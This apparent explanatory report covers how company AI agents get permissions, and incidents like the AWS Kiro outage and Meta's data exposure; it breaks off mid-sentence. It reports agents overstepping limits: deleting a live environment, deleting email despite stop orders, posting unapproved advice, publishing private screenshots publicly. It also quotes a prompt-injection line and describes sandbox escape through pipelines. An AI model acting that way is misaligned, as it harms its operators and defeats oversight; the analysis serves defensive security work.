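# AI agents used inside large companies: permissions, agent-to-agent messages and security incidents

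## What is an internal AI agent, and whose permissions does it use?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to choose actions, carry them out through software tools and act on the results. An internal agent is one that a company's own staff build or run on the company's systems. By 2026, internal agents were searching files, querying databases, changing code and posting messages at several large technology companies, often with no person checking each step. Each of these actions needs permission from another system, and that permission must belong to the employee who asked, the agent itself or the company as a whole. Whose permission the agent uses affects how much damage a mistake can do and whether anyone can later work out what happened.

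Microsoft's documentation for its identity service Entra divides an agent into four parts: a model that picks the next action, a set of tools such as file search or database access, a memory, and an "orchestration layer", the code that keeps the agent running until it reaches its goal or a stopping point. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) uses a breakdown that is more useful for security. It defines an agent as a tuple A = (M, T, E, P), where M is the language model, T the available tools, E the environment in which the tools run, and P the agent's authority and privileges. Problems arise when P exceeds the minimum the task requires, because the tools in T then run with the excess privileges.

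For example, a finance analyst might ask an agent to find out why the Leeds office overspent on travel in October and post a short explanation in the team's channel. The orchestration code passes this request to the model, along with a list of the available tools and what each one does. The model replies with a tool call, a line of structured text naming the file-search tool and some search words. The code runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. Those results include a budget spreadsheet but no individual trips, so the model makes a second call to query the expenses database. The query results show a sales conference with expensive late flights. A third call posts two sentences in the channel, the tool returns a confirmation, and the run ends.

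The model only outputs text and never opens a file itself. The surrounding code acts on that text with whatever credentials the code holds. The analyst did not choose any of the three steps and may not have known that the expenses database existed. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) grades AI systems from 0 (one request, one response) to 4 (planning, acting and learning continuously). The Leeds agent would be at about level 3, where a system plans and acts with little oversight, and the survey already rates that level as high risk.

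### What companies run

A Wall Street Journal report made Meta's internal agents public in March 2026. Slashdot's *Mark Zuckerberg Is Building an AI Agent To Help Him Be CEO* excerpts the report, and Fortune (2026) also covered it. According to the Journal's unnamed sources, employees use personal agents such as My Claw, which can access their chat logs and work files and contact colleagues, or the colleagues' own agents, on their behalf. Another tool, Second Brain, indexes and searches project documents. A Meta employee built it on Anthropic's model Claude and told colleagues it was "meant to be like an AI chief of staff". Meta's internal message board has a group where employees' personal agents talk to each other. AI use also counts in Meta's performance reviews, which gives staff a reason to build and run such tools even when their work doesn't need them.

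Business Insider revealed Google's Agent Smith the same month. Smith builds on Antigravity, Google's platform for coding agents, and can work with various internal tools in the background, according to Briefly's *Google employees have a new AI tool called 'Agent Smith'*. Employees can check on it and give it instructions from their phones, and Smith pulls documents from their profiles, according to Shopifreaks' *Google's internal AI coding agent "Agent Smith" became so popular* (2026). Demand grew until Google had to restrict access. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a statement on Google's behalf that over 40,000 of its software engineers use agentic coding every week.

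At Amazon, employees can use a tool named MeshClaw to create their own agents, which connect to workplace software and carry out tasks "on a user's behalf", according to a Financial Times report in Ars Technica, *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (2026). The agents can trigger code deployments and sort email, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*. The same reporting says that Amazon ranked staff by how much AI processing they consumed and that some used MeshClaw for unnecessary tasks to raise their numbers, which is a good reason to distrust usage figures in general.

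The e-commerce company Shopify and the payments company Stripe each use one agent for the whole firm. Every's *Agents for Hire* (2026) cites both as examples of a wider trend towards company-wide agents, which a firm can build, rent or buy. Shopify's agent, River, works in the company's Slack, a workplace chat service. Anyone can ask it in a public channel to read code, run tests, query the data warehouse or propose code changes. It does not accept private messages. Over one 30-day period in 2026, Shopify counted 59,918 River sessions in 5,170 channels, with a median of 19 minutes and 50 tool calls per session.

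Stripe launched its agent, Kai, in April 2026, mainly for people who do not write code. Stripe reports that 83% of the company uses Kai weekly and that it can draw on more than 1,000 skills and tools. Lenny's Newsletter's *Build your own company brain* puts the number of weekly users at more than 10,000. Both companies are describing their own work and emphasize its success, so their productivity claims should be treated with some caution. The session counts are more useful because they show how much activity now passes through agents.

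### Terms from computer security

When the Leeds agent queries the expenses database, the database must first check who is making the request, which is called authentication. The agent's code presents a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves identity. A token is a piece of data that an identity service issues after a successful sign-in. The database then checks whether that party is allowed to do what it has requested, which is called authorisation. If the analyst is allowed to read the Leeds expenses but not alter them, a request to alter them passes authentication but fails authorisation.

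Least privilege means giving a person or program only the permissions its task needs. For the Leeds request, those would be permission to read one budget file and one office's expenses, and to post in one channel. An audit log is a system's record of who did what and when. Investigators depend on it after something goes wrong, and its usefulness depends on how accurately it identifies who acted.

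Prompt injection is an attack specific to language models, in which an agent reads text planted in its material and follows it as an instruction. It works because the analyst's request and the contents of the files both reach the model as text, and nothing reliably marks one as an instruction and the other as information. Goel's example is a comment in a code repository telling an agent to ignore its previous instructions and delete all files. In a small test by Goel, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 behaved unsafely in nine of ten runs when repository files contained planted instructions. Ten runs on a 2025 model are weak evidence of how often newer models follow such instructions. Authentication and authorisation are no defence against the attack, because the agent's credential is genuine and it may well have permission to take the action.

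### Three ways to give an agent access

In the first arrangement, the agent uses its user's permissions. The analyst signs in and receives a token. The agent exchanges it for a second token that the expenses database accepts, and the database treats the query as the analyst's own. Microsoft calls this the on-behalf-of flow and describes the agent as acting "as if the user is performing" the actions. Its example is a support agent that reads the tickets its user may see. Slack says its built-in assistant, Slackbot, likewise shows only what the user can already access. My Claw and MeshClaw also appear to work this way, based on press descriptions.

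Having the agent use the analyst's permissions is a sensible default because the analyst cannot then use it to open a file that the analyst could not open alone. But an employee's permissions cover a whole job, and usually include many left over from earlier jobs, while the agent needs only enough for its current task. If the analyst can delete the budget folder, so can an agent with the analyst's full permissions. Microsoft's system lets a user delegate only some rights, but someone then has to decide which ones.

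The other weakness of the simplest version is that an investigator cannot tell from the log whether a person or a program acted. If the agent runs a query at 10:14, the database records that the analyst ran it, just as it would if the analyst had typed the query by hand.

In the second arrangement, the agent has its own identity and permissions. Microsoft recommends this for scheduled jobs, monitoring and other work that runs with no user present, and for an agent that sends email from its own mailbox. When an employee creates an agent in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents with little or no code, Entra gives the agent an identity and records the employee as its sponsor. An administrator could give a Leeds agent read access to travel expenses and nothing more, no matter how senior the person asking is. But the administrator has to know in advance what the agent will need,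 and an agent with too few permissions will keep failing.

Logs improve a good deal. Microsoft's audit records have a field named agentType, and any value other than "notAgentic" means that an agent took part. Activity under an agent's own identity appears among the events for software services. Some agents also have a user account, because certain systems accept only users, and that account's activity appears among the events for people, so a reader who doesn't check the field could mistake the agent for an employee. Even an entry that identifies the agent correctly doesn't show whose request started it, unless the system records that too.

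The third arrangement is a shared agent with broad company credentials. Goel describes one that helps developers across an organisation and holds credentials for proprietary source code and internal services. A developer without access to a repository can get its contents through the agent, because the repository checks only the agent's permissions. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy. Every system behind the agent logs all requests under the same account name, so the only record of who made a request is in the agent's conversation history, if the company keeps one.

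Companies build agents this way partly for convenience. Separate tokens for every user require extra machinery and, as Goel notes, can complicate the work when they are too narrow. Another reason is that several people may use an agent at once. In a typical River thread, one employee asks a question, a second joins with a correction, and River continues with both in view. It is not obvious whose permissions should apply from then on. Shopify lists a "credentials proxy" among River's components but doesn't explain whose permissions it supplies, so River may or may not be an agent of this third kind. Its public threads preserve a record of who asked for what, which an ordinary shared account would lose. However, other Shopify employees can by default read River conversations, including whatever River posts in them.

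### Why rules for people fit agents badly

Companies have run automated software under its own accounts for decades, but agents differ from the software those accounts were built for. Microsoft's older application identities are designed for a stable program with a known owner and a managed lifecycle, whereas an agent might exist for a few minutes, or an automated workflow might create and destroy agents thousands of times a day. The larger difference is that an engineer can read a conventional script, list the calls it makes and grant exactly those permissions, but an agent's calls depend on what it finds as it works. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask industry how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

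Goel's test suggests that companies can't rely on an agent with broad permissions to use only the ones it needs. The task required only reading and writing files, but in four of ten runs the agent went beyond the intended scope by using a tool that can run any command on the machine.

Access rules for people also rely implicitly on people being slow and not very curious. Braintree's *Who answers for the AI agent your team built last week?* (2026) gives the example of a site with salary data that someone once shared with the entire company. Braintree sells Microsoft services and has an interest in the subject, but the example is sound. Such a site can go unnoticed for years, but an agent that searches it will answer salary questions for everyone in the company, and every permission check will pass.

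Agents are harder to supervise when they act quickly and in large numbers. A River session of median length, with the median number of tool calls, makes a call about every 23 seconds, and Shopify runs roughly 2,000 sessions a day in total. Nobody can approve each call at that rate. Many runs also have no one watching. Agent Smith works in the background, and Shopify's platform has an automation mode, for jobs such as code review, in which an outside system wakes the agent with "often no human in the loop". One Kai session reached 932 turns. Lazer and colleagues observe that most current controls are designed for AI that is short-lived, supervised or narrow in scope, none of which describes these deployments well.

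Software development has a partial remedy, because people can review code changes before they take effect. According to Stripe's *Developer keynote*, the company's coding agents, called minions, ship more than 1,000 code changes a week, which people review and approve. Stripe points out that office work has few such safeguards. There is no automatic test for a compliance summary, and no equivalent of the version history that lets programmers undo a mistake.

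Stripe also found a case that no list of personal permissions can handle. An employee may be allowed to see the data of two unrelated customers, yet Stripe forbids combining the two in one analysis. The employee's token is valid for both, so checking it doesn't prevent this. The platform has to base access on the task and keep the second customer's data out of a session that already holds the first's. Booth and colleagues raise the related problem of how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has aggregated, and whether the user may see the combined answer.

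Employees can also build their own agents. Before Kai, Stripe staff had made more than 4,000 with an internal no-code tool, and the company found them increasingly hard to monitor and maintain. Google began rolling out Workspace Studio to its business customers in December 2025. Law (2026) notes in *Is Google Workspace Studio's Rollout Already Ahead of Your Governance Policy?* that it lets any employee put an agent to work on company data without coding or approval from the IT department. Companies usually buy traditional business software or have a development team build it, and someone at that stage can ask what it connects to. A sales manager can create an agent by describing it in plain English, without any such review, and the agent may keep running after the manager changes jobs.

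Microsoft's guidance, as Braintree summarises it, sorts agents by reach. Personal and team agents that use only what their maker can already see need little formal process, agents for other teams go through a review managed by the IT department, and professional developers build the critical ones. This is reasonable, but it exempts from that review the agents that use one employee's permissions, which may be very broad. A common standard is some way off. NIST has published a summary of the comments on its draft, but its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI is the page's abbreviation for "super intelligence") still lists the project as soliciting comments.

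## How can an agent breach access controls without breaking in?

Authentication and authorisation don't check whether anyone intended an action or where the data will go next, so an agent can expose files or take down a service while every check works as designed. It might act with all the rights of the person running it, or use its own broad rights for someone who has none. It might also give bad advice to someone who does have the rights, or copy internal material to a place the company doesn't control. Since December 2025, incidents at Amazon, Meta and several hundred other organisations have included all of these except an agent using its rights for someone who has none. That problem is the oldest of the four but has the least public documentation involving AI agents.

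### Inheriting the operator's rights

Amazon's cloud service, AWS, groups permissions into roles. An engineer signs in, takes on a role and receives credentials, which are often stored in the settings or files of their working environment. If the engineer starts a coding agent there, the agent's commands can use the same credentials. If the agent runs a command to delete a database, the command uses those credentials, and AWS deletes the database if the role allows it.

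Goel calls this "ambient authority", rights that a program inherits from the environment it runs in without anyone granting them for the task. In all ten runs of Goel's small test, the agent accessed secrets held in environment variables (named values that an operating system passes to the programs it starts). A better model wouldn't remove the exposure, because any command the agent runs in that environment can read the same values.

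The best-known case is an outage of AWS Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they are spending on AWS. The Financial Times reported it in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes in mid-December 2025. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the outage lasted 13 hours. This is an ordinary way to repair a test system that nobody depends on, but customers of a live system lose the service until the rebuild is finished.

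According to the newspaper's sources, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of their operators and gave them the same permissions. They also said that a change like this would normally need a second person's approval, but these engineers didn't need it. One senior AWS employee said that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", and described the resulting outages as "small but entirely foreseeable".

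Amazon published a rebuttal the next day, attributing the interruption to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and denying that AI was the cause. It said the outage had affected one service in one of 39 geographic regions and that no customer had contacted the company about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer had been using a role with "broader permissions than expected". Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes the company as blaming "user error, not AI error". Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence.

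The Financial Times and Amazon also disagreed about a second incident. The newspaper reported that it involved a different Amazon coding tool, Amazon Q Developer, and that Amazon had acknowledged it but said only that it hadn't hit a customer-facing AWS service. Amazon's rebuttal called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". An AWS spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event took place elsewhere within Amazon. Both sides therefore accept that there was a second event, but disagree about which part of the company it happened in. Very little else about it is public.

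Amazon has a good case for blaming permissions. If the engineer's role had not allowed deletion, Kiro's plan would have failed at the first forbidden command, whatever the model's reasoning, and Cost Explorer would have stayed up. Conventional software with too much access can also do more damage than Kiro did. In October 2025, a 15-hour AWS outage disrupted Snapchat, Fortnite, Venmo and other services, and Engadget notes that Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software.

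But a wide role doesn't explain why anything tried to delete the environment. The Financial Times's sources say an engineer gave the agent a problem and the agent chose deletion as the solution. On that account, "user error" explains less than it would if the engineer had typed the command by mistake. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied the sources' account. Amazon has talked about the role but avoided discussing the agent's choice. The outage most likely needed both a role that permitted the deletion and an agent that chose it.

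Amazon also argued that Kiro "requests authorization before taking any action" by default. But Kiro's current *Privacy and security* documentation, updated in August 2026, describes a default mode called Autopilot, in which the agent applies most file changes immediately and the user can review them afterwards. Commands need approval by default, but users can keep a list of trusted ones, and Kiro checks only whether the start of a command matches an entry on that list. An engineer who trusts everything beginning with "aws", to avoid approving harmless look-ups, also trusts the "aws" commands that delete things. The settings may have been different in December 2025. Even the default settings from that time wouldn't establish what happened, since the engineer may have changed them or approved the deletion without reading it closely.

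Kiro's *Security considerations* warns that the agent may interpret requests in unexpected ways. In its example, a user asks the agent to "optimize" a customer's servers, and the agent shuts them down. The same page tells users that they are "responsible for all actions performed by Kiro". Under that rule, Amazon would count every bad decision by the agent as user error. This may be a reasonable way to assign responsibility, but it makes "user error" nearly useless as a description of the cause.

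The newspaper's version is also hard to verify, because it depends on anonymous employees and Amazon's postmortem is internal. Outsiders can't check what the engineer asked for or which commands ran. After the outage, Amazon introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. A company would sensibly add peer review after a purely human mistake too, so The Decoder's view that these measures fit poorly with the claim of user error seems too strong. The new rule does suggest that one engineer could previously change a live system alone, with or without an agent. Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers generally shouldn't be able to run commands in production at all. The Stack noted that Amazon hadn't specified who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers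 an agent's access.

Telling an agent to ask before acting is a much weaker safeguard than withholding the permission to act. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, described asking an agent built on the open-source platform OpenClaw to review an email inbox and confirm before acting. The agent started deleting messages and continued despite several orders to stop, until Yue ran to another device and halted it. Yue said the software had dropped the safety instruction when it shortened the agent's working text to save space. VentureBeat, which recounts the episode, could not verify it independently. The agent had permission to delete email throughout, so if Yue is right, the only safeguard was an instruction in the model's input.

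### Lending rights to people who lack them

The confused deputy, a program that lends its permissions to people who lack them, is much older than AI agents. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) takes the idea from what he called a "nearly true story" at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates code into machine code, in a directory called SYSX. Anyone could run the compiler and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in SYSX. Ordinary users couldn't write to that directory, so the engineers gave the compiler permission to write there.

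SYSX also held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL. A user learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the place to put the debugging output. When the compiler tried to open BILL for writing, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had a licence for the directory, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

It is hard to say which part of this was broken. The user had no right to write to BILL, and never did so directly. The compiler had the right and used it, and the operating system applied its rule correctly. Hardy's answer is that the compiler had both the user's permissions, because the user had started it, and its own licence for SYSX. It was supposed to use the licence for the statistics and the user's permissions for the debugging output, but it had no way to indicate to the operating system which one it was using. The code was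 correct until somebody later added the licence.

Hardy finds fault with each of the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write to SYSX, but somebody with legitimate access might want output there. It could refuse to write to BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and the programmers would have to update the list of protected files whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare's engineers did let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but soon found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy prefers "capabilities", references that identify a file and carry the permission to use it, so that a user can't point a program at a file they have no right to use.

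A shared company agent can fail in the same way. Suppose Tom manages a warehouse and Priya runs payroll. Both use an agent that reads files through an account named office-agent. Tom can open `warehouse/rota_2026.xlsx` but not `payroll/salaries_2026.xlsx`. The agent's account can open both, because Priya's team needs help with payroll questions.

1. Tom asks the agent to draft next year's staffing budget for the warehouse.
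2. The model calls the file-search tool with the words "Leeds warehouse staff costs". The search runs under office-agent and returns both files.
3. The model asks to open the salary file. The file server finds office-agent on the list of permitted readers and sends the contents.
4. The agent writes a budget with one line for each employee, and gives it to Tom.

Tom now knows what everyone in the warehouse earns, though he did nothing wrong. If the agent had presented Tom's token in step 3, the server would have refused the request.

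The Tymshare accident also has a direct equivalent. Suppose Tom, a warehouse manager, asks office-agent to save the draft in the finance folder as `budget_2026.xlsx`, and the finance director's approved budget already has that name. Tom can't write to the folder, but office-agent can, so it overwrites the approved budget with his draft, even if nobody intended it.

An agent is worse than the compiler in one respect, because it picks the files itself. The Tymshare user had to find out that BILL existed and type its name, whereas Tom had never heard of the salary file and the agent found it because it was relevant to the job. The compiler also took the file name from the user in one known place, so a programmer could at least inspect that line of code. An agent accepts requests in ordinary language. A developer could instruct it to check whether Tom is allowed to see each file, but this repeats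 one of Hardy's patches and relies on a language model applying the company's access rules correctly every time.

The agent itself can also borrow another system's rights. Software companies test and release code with automated pipelines, which often hold credentials for live systems. Goel describes an agent that is confined to a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to keep it away from other systems, but is allowed to start a pipeline. The agent can write a script and have the pipeline run it with the pipeline's own credentials. The sandbox still works as intended, but the script runs outside it. In Goel's experiment, pipeline scripts sent secrets out in all ten unprotected runs. A pipeline that fails may also print a token in its error logs, where the agent can read it.

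Hardy's billing file remains the clearest documented case. The shared agent in Goel's paper and the example of Tom and Priya are hypothetical, and the best-known incident that journalists have put in this category, at Meta, doesn't belong there. The shortage of cases may not mean much, because a company whose logs record every request under the agent's name would have trouble noticing that the wrong person had received a file, and would have little reason to announce it if it did. According to VentureBeat, the software security organisation OWASP listed the confused deputy as a named threat in its February 2026 guidance on MCP servers, the programs that connect agents to outside tools. VentureBeat recommends checking whether such a server applies each user's own permissions or gives every caller the same access.

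### Acting through a person

In March 2026, Meta employees had access for almost two hours to company and user data that they weren't authorised to see. The Information broke the story after seeing internal communications and an incident report, and The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) added a detailed reply from Meta. According to these reports, an employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent did so, then posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval, although the answer was meant only for the engineer. An employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and the resulting change exposed the data. Meta classed the incident as Sev 1, its second-highest severity level.

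According to Meta, the agent took no technical action beyond posting a message with advice, though it may have had permission to do more. The employee who followed the advice made the change that exposed the data, presumably with permissions they legitimately held. An access check at that point would have found an authorised employee making a permitted change.

In the Meta incident, an employee who already had the power to expose the data did so on an agent's bad advice. Many retellings get this wrong. SentiSense's *Meta Experiences Large Sensitive Data Leak Due to AI Agent Error* says the agent exposed the data autonomously and "bypassed identity and access management". Nothing in Meta's statement or the reporting by The Verge and The Information supports that. VentureBeat doesn't claim a bypass, but presents the agent as a privileged program that passed every identity check, and calls the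 pattern a confused deputy. VentureBeat uses the term for almost any case in which an agent with valid credentials does the wrong thing. Hardy's deputy uses its own authority to do something the requester could not do. The term doesn't fit the Meta incident, because the agent did not use its own authority to give anyone access to the data.

Correcting the label matters because the wrong one leads to defences that would not have worked. Making the agent use only its user's permissions prevents a confused deputy, but it would not have helped here, and neither would removing all of the agent's access to the exposed data. Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI safety company RAIDS AI, said in ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* that the agent "just needed a human to trust its output". Kairinos sells into this market, but his observation fits the known facts better than most of the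 coverage does.

Smaller errors have also spread. VentureBeat and SentiSense date the exposure to March 18, but that is the day Meta confirmed it to The Information, which placed the episode in the previous week. ITPro says the exposure lasted more than two hours, while The Verge says "almost two hours". An OECD database entry, *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident*, has an AI-generated explanation that refers to "Meta's OpenClaw", but the tool was Meta's own, and both Meta and The Information described it only as similar to OpenClaw.

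Accounts also differ on whether the reply was labelled as coming from an AI, mostly because some don't mention it. Meta's spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, told The Verge that a disclaimer in the footer identified the author as a bot, and that the employee's own reply in the thread showed they knew this. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* also describes the post as labelled. ITPro doesn't mention a label, so a reader could easily think the employee had mistaken the agent for a colleague. Meta benefits from the version in which the employee knew, because it shifts some of the blame from the tool to the person, but that version is still better supported.

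If it is true, the label didn't help much, and this may be typical. TechTarget's article on Kiro cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells a code-checking tool. In the survey, 96% did not trust AI-written code to be functionally correct, yet only 48% always checked it before adding it to their projects. Readers who are warned that a machine wrote an answer still have to work out whether it is right, and people who ask technical questions on a forum often can't easily do that.

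Clayton also argued that a person could have posted the same bad advice, and that the incident would not have happened if the engineer who acted on it had known better or made other checks. Both statements are fair. The Verge replied that a person might have tested the advice further before sharing it. That is plausible, but it isn't clear how much the engineer who consulted the agent would have tested it, or whether that engineer planned to post it. If the engineer would have pasted it into the thread without reading it, an approval step would have made no difference. Meta hasn't published the advice or explained which change exposed the data, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the mistake was.

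Amazon described a similar chain of events on its retail site the same month. Fortune (2026) reported that internal documents for an operations meeting originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting. Amazon responded publicly that only one of the outages under review involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

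This was an outage, not a data exposure, and Amazon doesn't specify whether the tool was an agent. The mechanism still matters because the model may have summarised its source accurately. Old wiki pages are common in large companies, and an engineer who opens one can often tell its age from the date at the top or the name of a team that no longer exists. When a tool turns the page into a direct answer, those clues can disappear, leaving the engineer with an instruction and no sign that it is three years old.

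Amazon maintains that the cause was "unrelated to AI" because its systems let one team's mistake spread further than it should have. It made the same argument about Cost Explorer, and in both cases the argument doesn't account for the AI's role. Better limits would have contained the damage, but the mistake happened while the engineer was following inaccurate advice from an AI tool.

### Publishing from an employee's own account

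An agent can also expose data by moving it beyond the reach of the company's access controls. In September 2026 the security company Glow reported finding more than 13,000 internal images on public pages of GitHub, a site where companies store and review code. Glow's *PixelLeak* traces them to developers at over 300 organisations, including a leading AI lab and several Fortune 500 companies. Corvin (2026) puts the number at 343 in *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms*.

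The cause was a gap in GitHub's features. When developers change how a screen looks, reviewers want to see pictures from before and after. A person using a web browser can attach these to the proposed change, and GitHub stores them. Coding agents work by typing text commands, and Glow found that they had no way to attach an image with those commands. Agents told to show reviewers these pictures therefore had to put them somewhere else. Many created a public repository, uploaded the pictures there and linked to them from the private review page. The reviewers could then see the pictures, but so could anyone else who came across the repository.

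Glow reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the model Opus 5. The researchers asked the agent to change the colour of a header in a private Minesweeper project and show them the result. According to the reasoning Glow recorded, the agent worked out that pictures stored in a private repository would appear broken to reviewers, because GitHub's image service fetches them without signing in. It also seems to have been instructed to leave only one file in the project. It concluded that it had to host the pictures elsewhere and created a public repository for them. In the published reasoning, the agent considered at length whether the reviewers could see the images, but did not consider who else could.

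One laboratory run can't show how often agents do this. The instruction about a single file also ruled out some alternatives, which may have made the public repository more likely. Glow considers the reasoning representative of many of the affected organisations. That is plausible, since many of them ended up with the same kind of repository, but a public repository preserves the images and not necessarily the reasoning behind them.

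The agent needed two permissions, and it had both legitimately through the developer. The developer could read the private project and, like any GitHub user, create public repositories under a personal username. No check considered the two permissions together, so nothing prevented the agent from reading with one and publishing with the other. The original repository stayed private, so an audit of its access list would have found nothing wrong.

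The leak was also hard to find because, in 93% of cases, the images were in a repository that an employee had created under a personal account, outside the section of GitHub that the company administers. At a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, a developer asked an agent to verify a repair to an internal billing screen. The agent posted images that included a utility company's billing records to a new public repository in the developer's personal account. The manufacturer's security team hadn't noticed, and the images were still public when Glow got in touch. Scanners that search GitHub for leaked secrets are little help because most of them read text, not images.

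Some of the images may not have come from an agent improvising. Developers at around a third of the affected organisations ran gitshot, a small open-source program that publishes screenshots for code reviews. At several large companies the agent found gitshot by itself, but a person can also install it, and a careless developer could have made the same mistake without AI. At a payments company, four employees each had a gitshot repository. At a financial services firm, the published material included a withdrawal screen for a named client and two video recordings of the console that staff use to move money. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, attributes the whole collection to coding agents, but the evidence doesn't support that for every image. Glow also sells security products, and although anyone could have downloaded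 the images, that doesn't prove a stranger did.

The most complete leak was at a software vendor, where agents working for several engineers began posting review screenshots publicly in early July as a workaround for a missing upload button. Within a week, more than a dozen agents had saved the method as a skill, a set of written instructions an agent can load and reuse, and were applying it to every development ticket. They uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, with descriptions of features still weeks or months from release.

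## What new risks arise when agents message one another?

The software vendor's agents shared only a method. Agents can also send each other requests, which creates two problems that a single agent doesn't have. An agent can get something done in a system it can't access by asking another agent that has access. The agent that receives the request often can't tell which person, if any, wanted it.

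### What each channel tells the receiver

In a chat service or forum, each message has a display name and an underlying account ID. On the chat service Discord, users can change their display name at any time, but the ID stays the same. An agent can use the ID to identify the account that posted a message, but the ID doesn't show whether somebody else asked the sender to post it or what the sender has the right to ask for. The same is true of message boards, such as the one Meta's agents use and the one that about 1,200 agents at OpenAI found.

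Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol that lets one agent hand work to another. Google started it, and the Linux Foundation now oversees it. According to its documentation, A2A messages carry no user identity. The sending agent presents a credential in the HTTP header, which is separate from the content of the web request. That credential may identify a user, an application or both, so the receiver might be able to identify the finance agent but not the analyst who made the request.

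Version 1.0, released in March 2026, leaves each company to decide what an authenticated caller may do. It also has no field that names the operation the sender wants, according to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026). AGNTCY is an open-source project that builds identity tools for agents, so it has an interest in pointing out the gap. The receiving agent has to work out from ordinary prose whether the sender wants a report on a payment service or a restart of it. A company that permits reports and forbids restarts therefore can't enforce that rule when the message arrives, only later, when the receiving agent calls a tool.

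A2A gives the receiver some help. An agent can publish a signed "agent card" that lists its skills and address. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that a valid signature proves nobody altered the card, but the company still has to decide whether it trusts the signer. An agent that lacks the authority for a step can also pause and pass a request for approval back up the chain until it reaches a person. The protocol doesn't define what the approval covers, how long it lasts or how to withdraw it.

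Shared files and memory give the receiving agent even less information about who wrote the text. An agent that loads a notes file at the start of each session gets text with no sender. The file system may record who last saved the file, but the model gets that information only if the surrounding code adds it. On the OpenClaw platform, an agent's memory and its operating instructions are both files of this kind, and the agent can edit them. An instruction that somebody slips into one of these files can still affect what the agent does days later.

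Agents also interact through shared services, such as a support ticket system. One agent reads a ticket, and the platform finds another agent to finish the job. The second agent may run with the permissions of the employee who started the process while working from text that someone else wrote in the ticket.

### Why permissions add up

Let P(b) be the set of systems that agent b can use with its own permissions. If every agent fulfils the requests of others, the systems that agent a can reach are

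R(a) = ∪ P(b)

where the union covers a itself and every agent that a's requests can get to, directly or through other agents.

Suppose a company has ten agents and each has access to three systems, with no overlap. If any agent can send requests to any other, each can reach all thirty systems, directly or through another agent. No administrator has changed a permission, and a review of any one agent's permissions would still list only three systems.

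An agent's reach depends on where its requests can eventually go, including through agents it can't message directly. If the agents form a ring in which each can message only the next one, a request can still get to the last agent in nine steps, so every agent still reaches thirty systems.

| Who can send requests to whom | Systems within reach |
|---|---|
| Nobody sends requests | 3 for each agent |
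| Two separate groups of five | 15 for each agent |
| The same two groups, but one agent in the first can also ask one in the second | 30 for each agent in the first group, 15 in the second |
| All ten, directly or through others | 30 for each agent |
| One coordinator asks the other nine, which only answer | 30 for the coordinator, 3 for each of the others |

The third row shows the setup that an administrator could most easily create by accident. A single new connection doubles the reach of five agents, four of which the administrator did not change.

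*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) makes this argument formally. In its model, a group of agents can reach exactly what one agent holding all their permissions could reach. Splitting permissions among agents that will act for each other therefore provides no protection by itself, so companies need to review the whole group rather than each agent separately.

In a related result, *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two sets of capabilities can each be safe alone and still produce a forbidden outcome together. For example, one agent can read the payroll file but can't contact anyone outside the company, while another can email outside addresses but can't open the payroll file. Neither can leak salaries alone, but together they can. The proof depends on outcomes that need two capabilities at once. A security team that maps its agents with boxes and arrows could miss these outcomes,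 because a diagram that only records which single capability leads to which other one can't represent them.

The formula describes the worst case, since agents refuse some requests. How often they refuse varies a lot. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) found that every model tested carried out a harmful request when another agent made it, but those models are now well over a year old. In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) tried eight attacks on 15 newer models. Among the models that completed the whole evaluation, refusal rates ranged from 38% to 100%, and the most expensive model refused only half. Eight attacks are too few to give precise rates, but they show that paying more for a model doesn't guarantee more refusals.

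Refusal also works only if a request looks wrong. Tom's request for a warehouse budget was reasonable, but it exposed his colleagues' salaries. If his agent had passed it to the payroll agent, the payroll agent would have had no obvious reason to refuse.

### When the requester's rights travel with the request

The arithmetic changes if each request carries the rights of the employee who first made it, and every system checks those rights as well as the agent's. If P(u) is the set of systems that employee u may use, then the reach of agent a when working for u is

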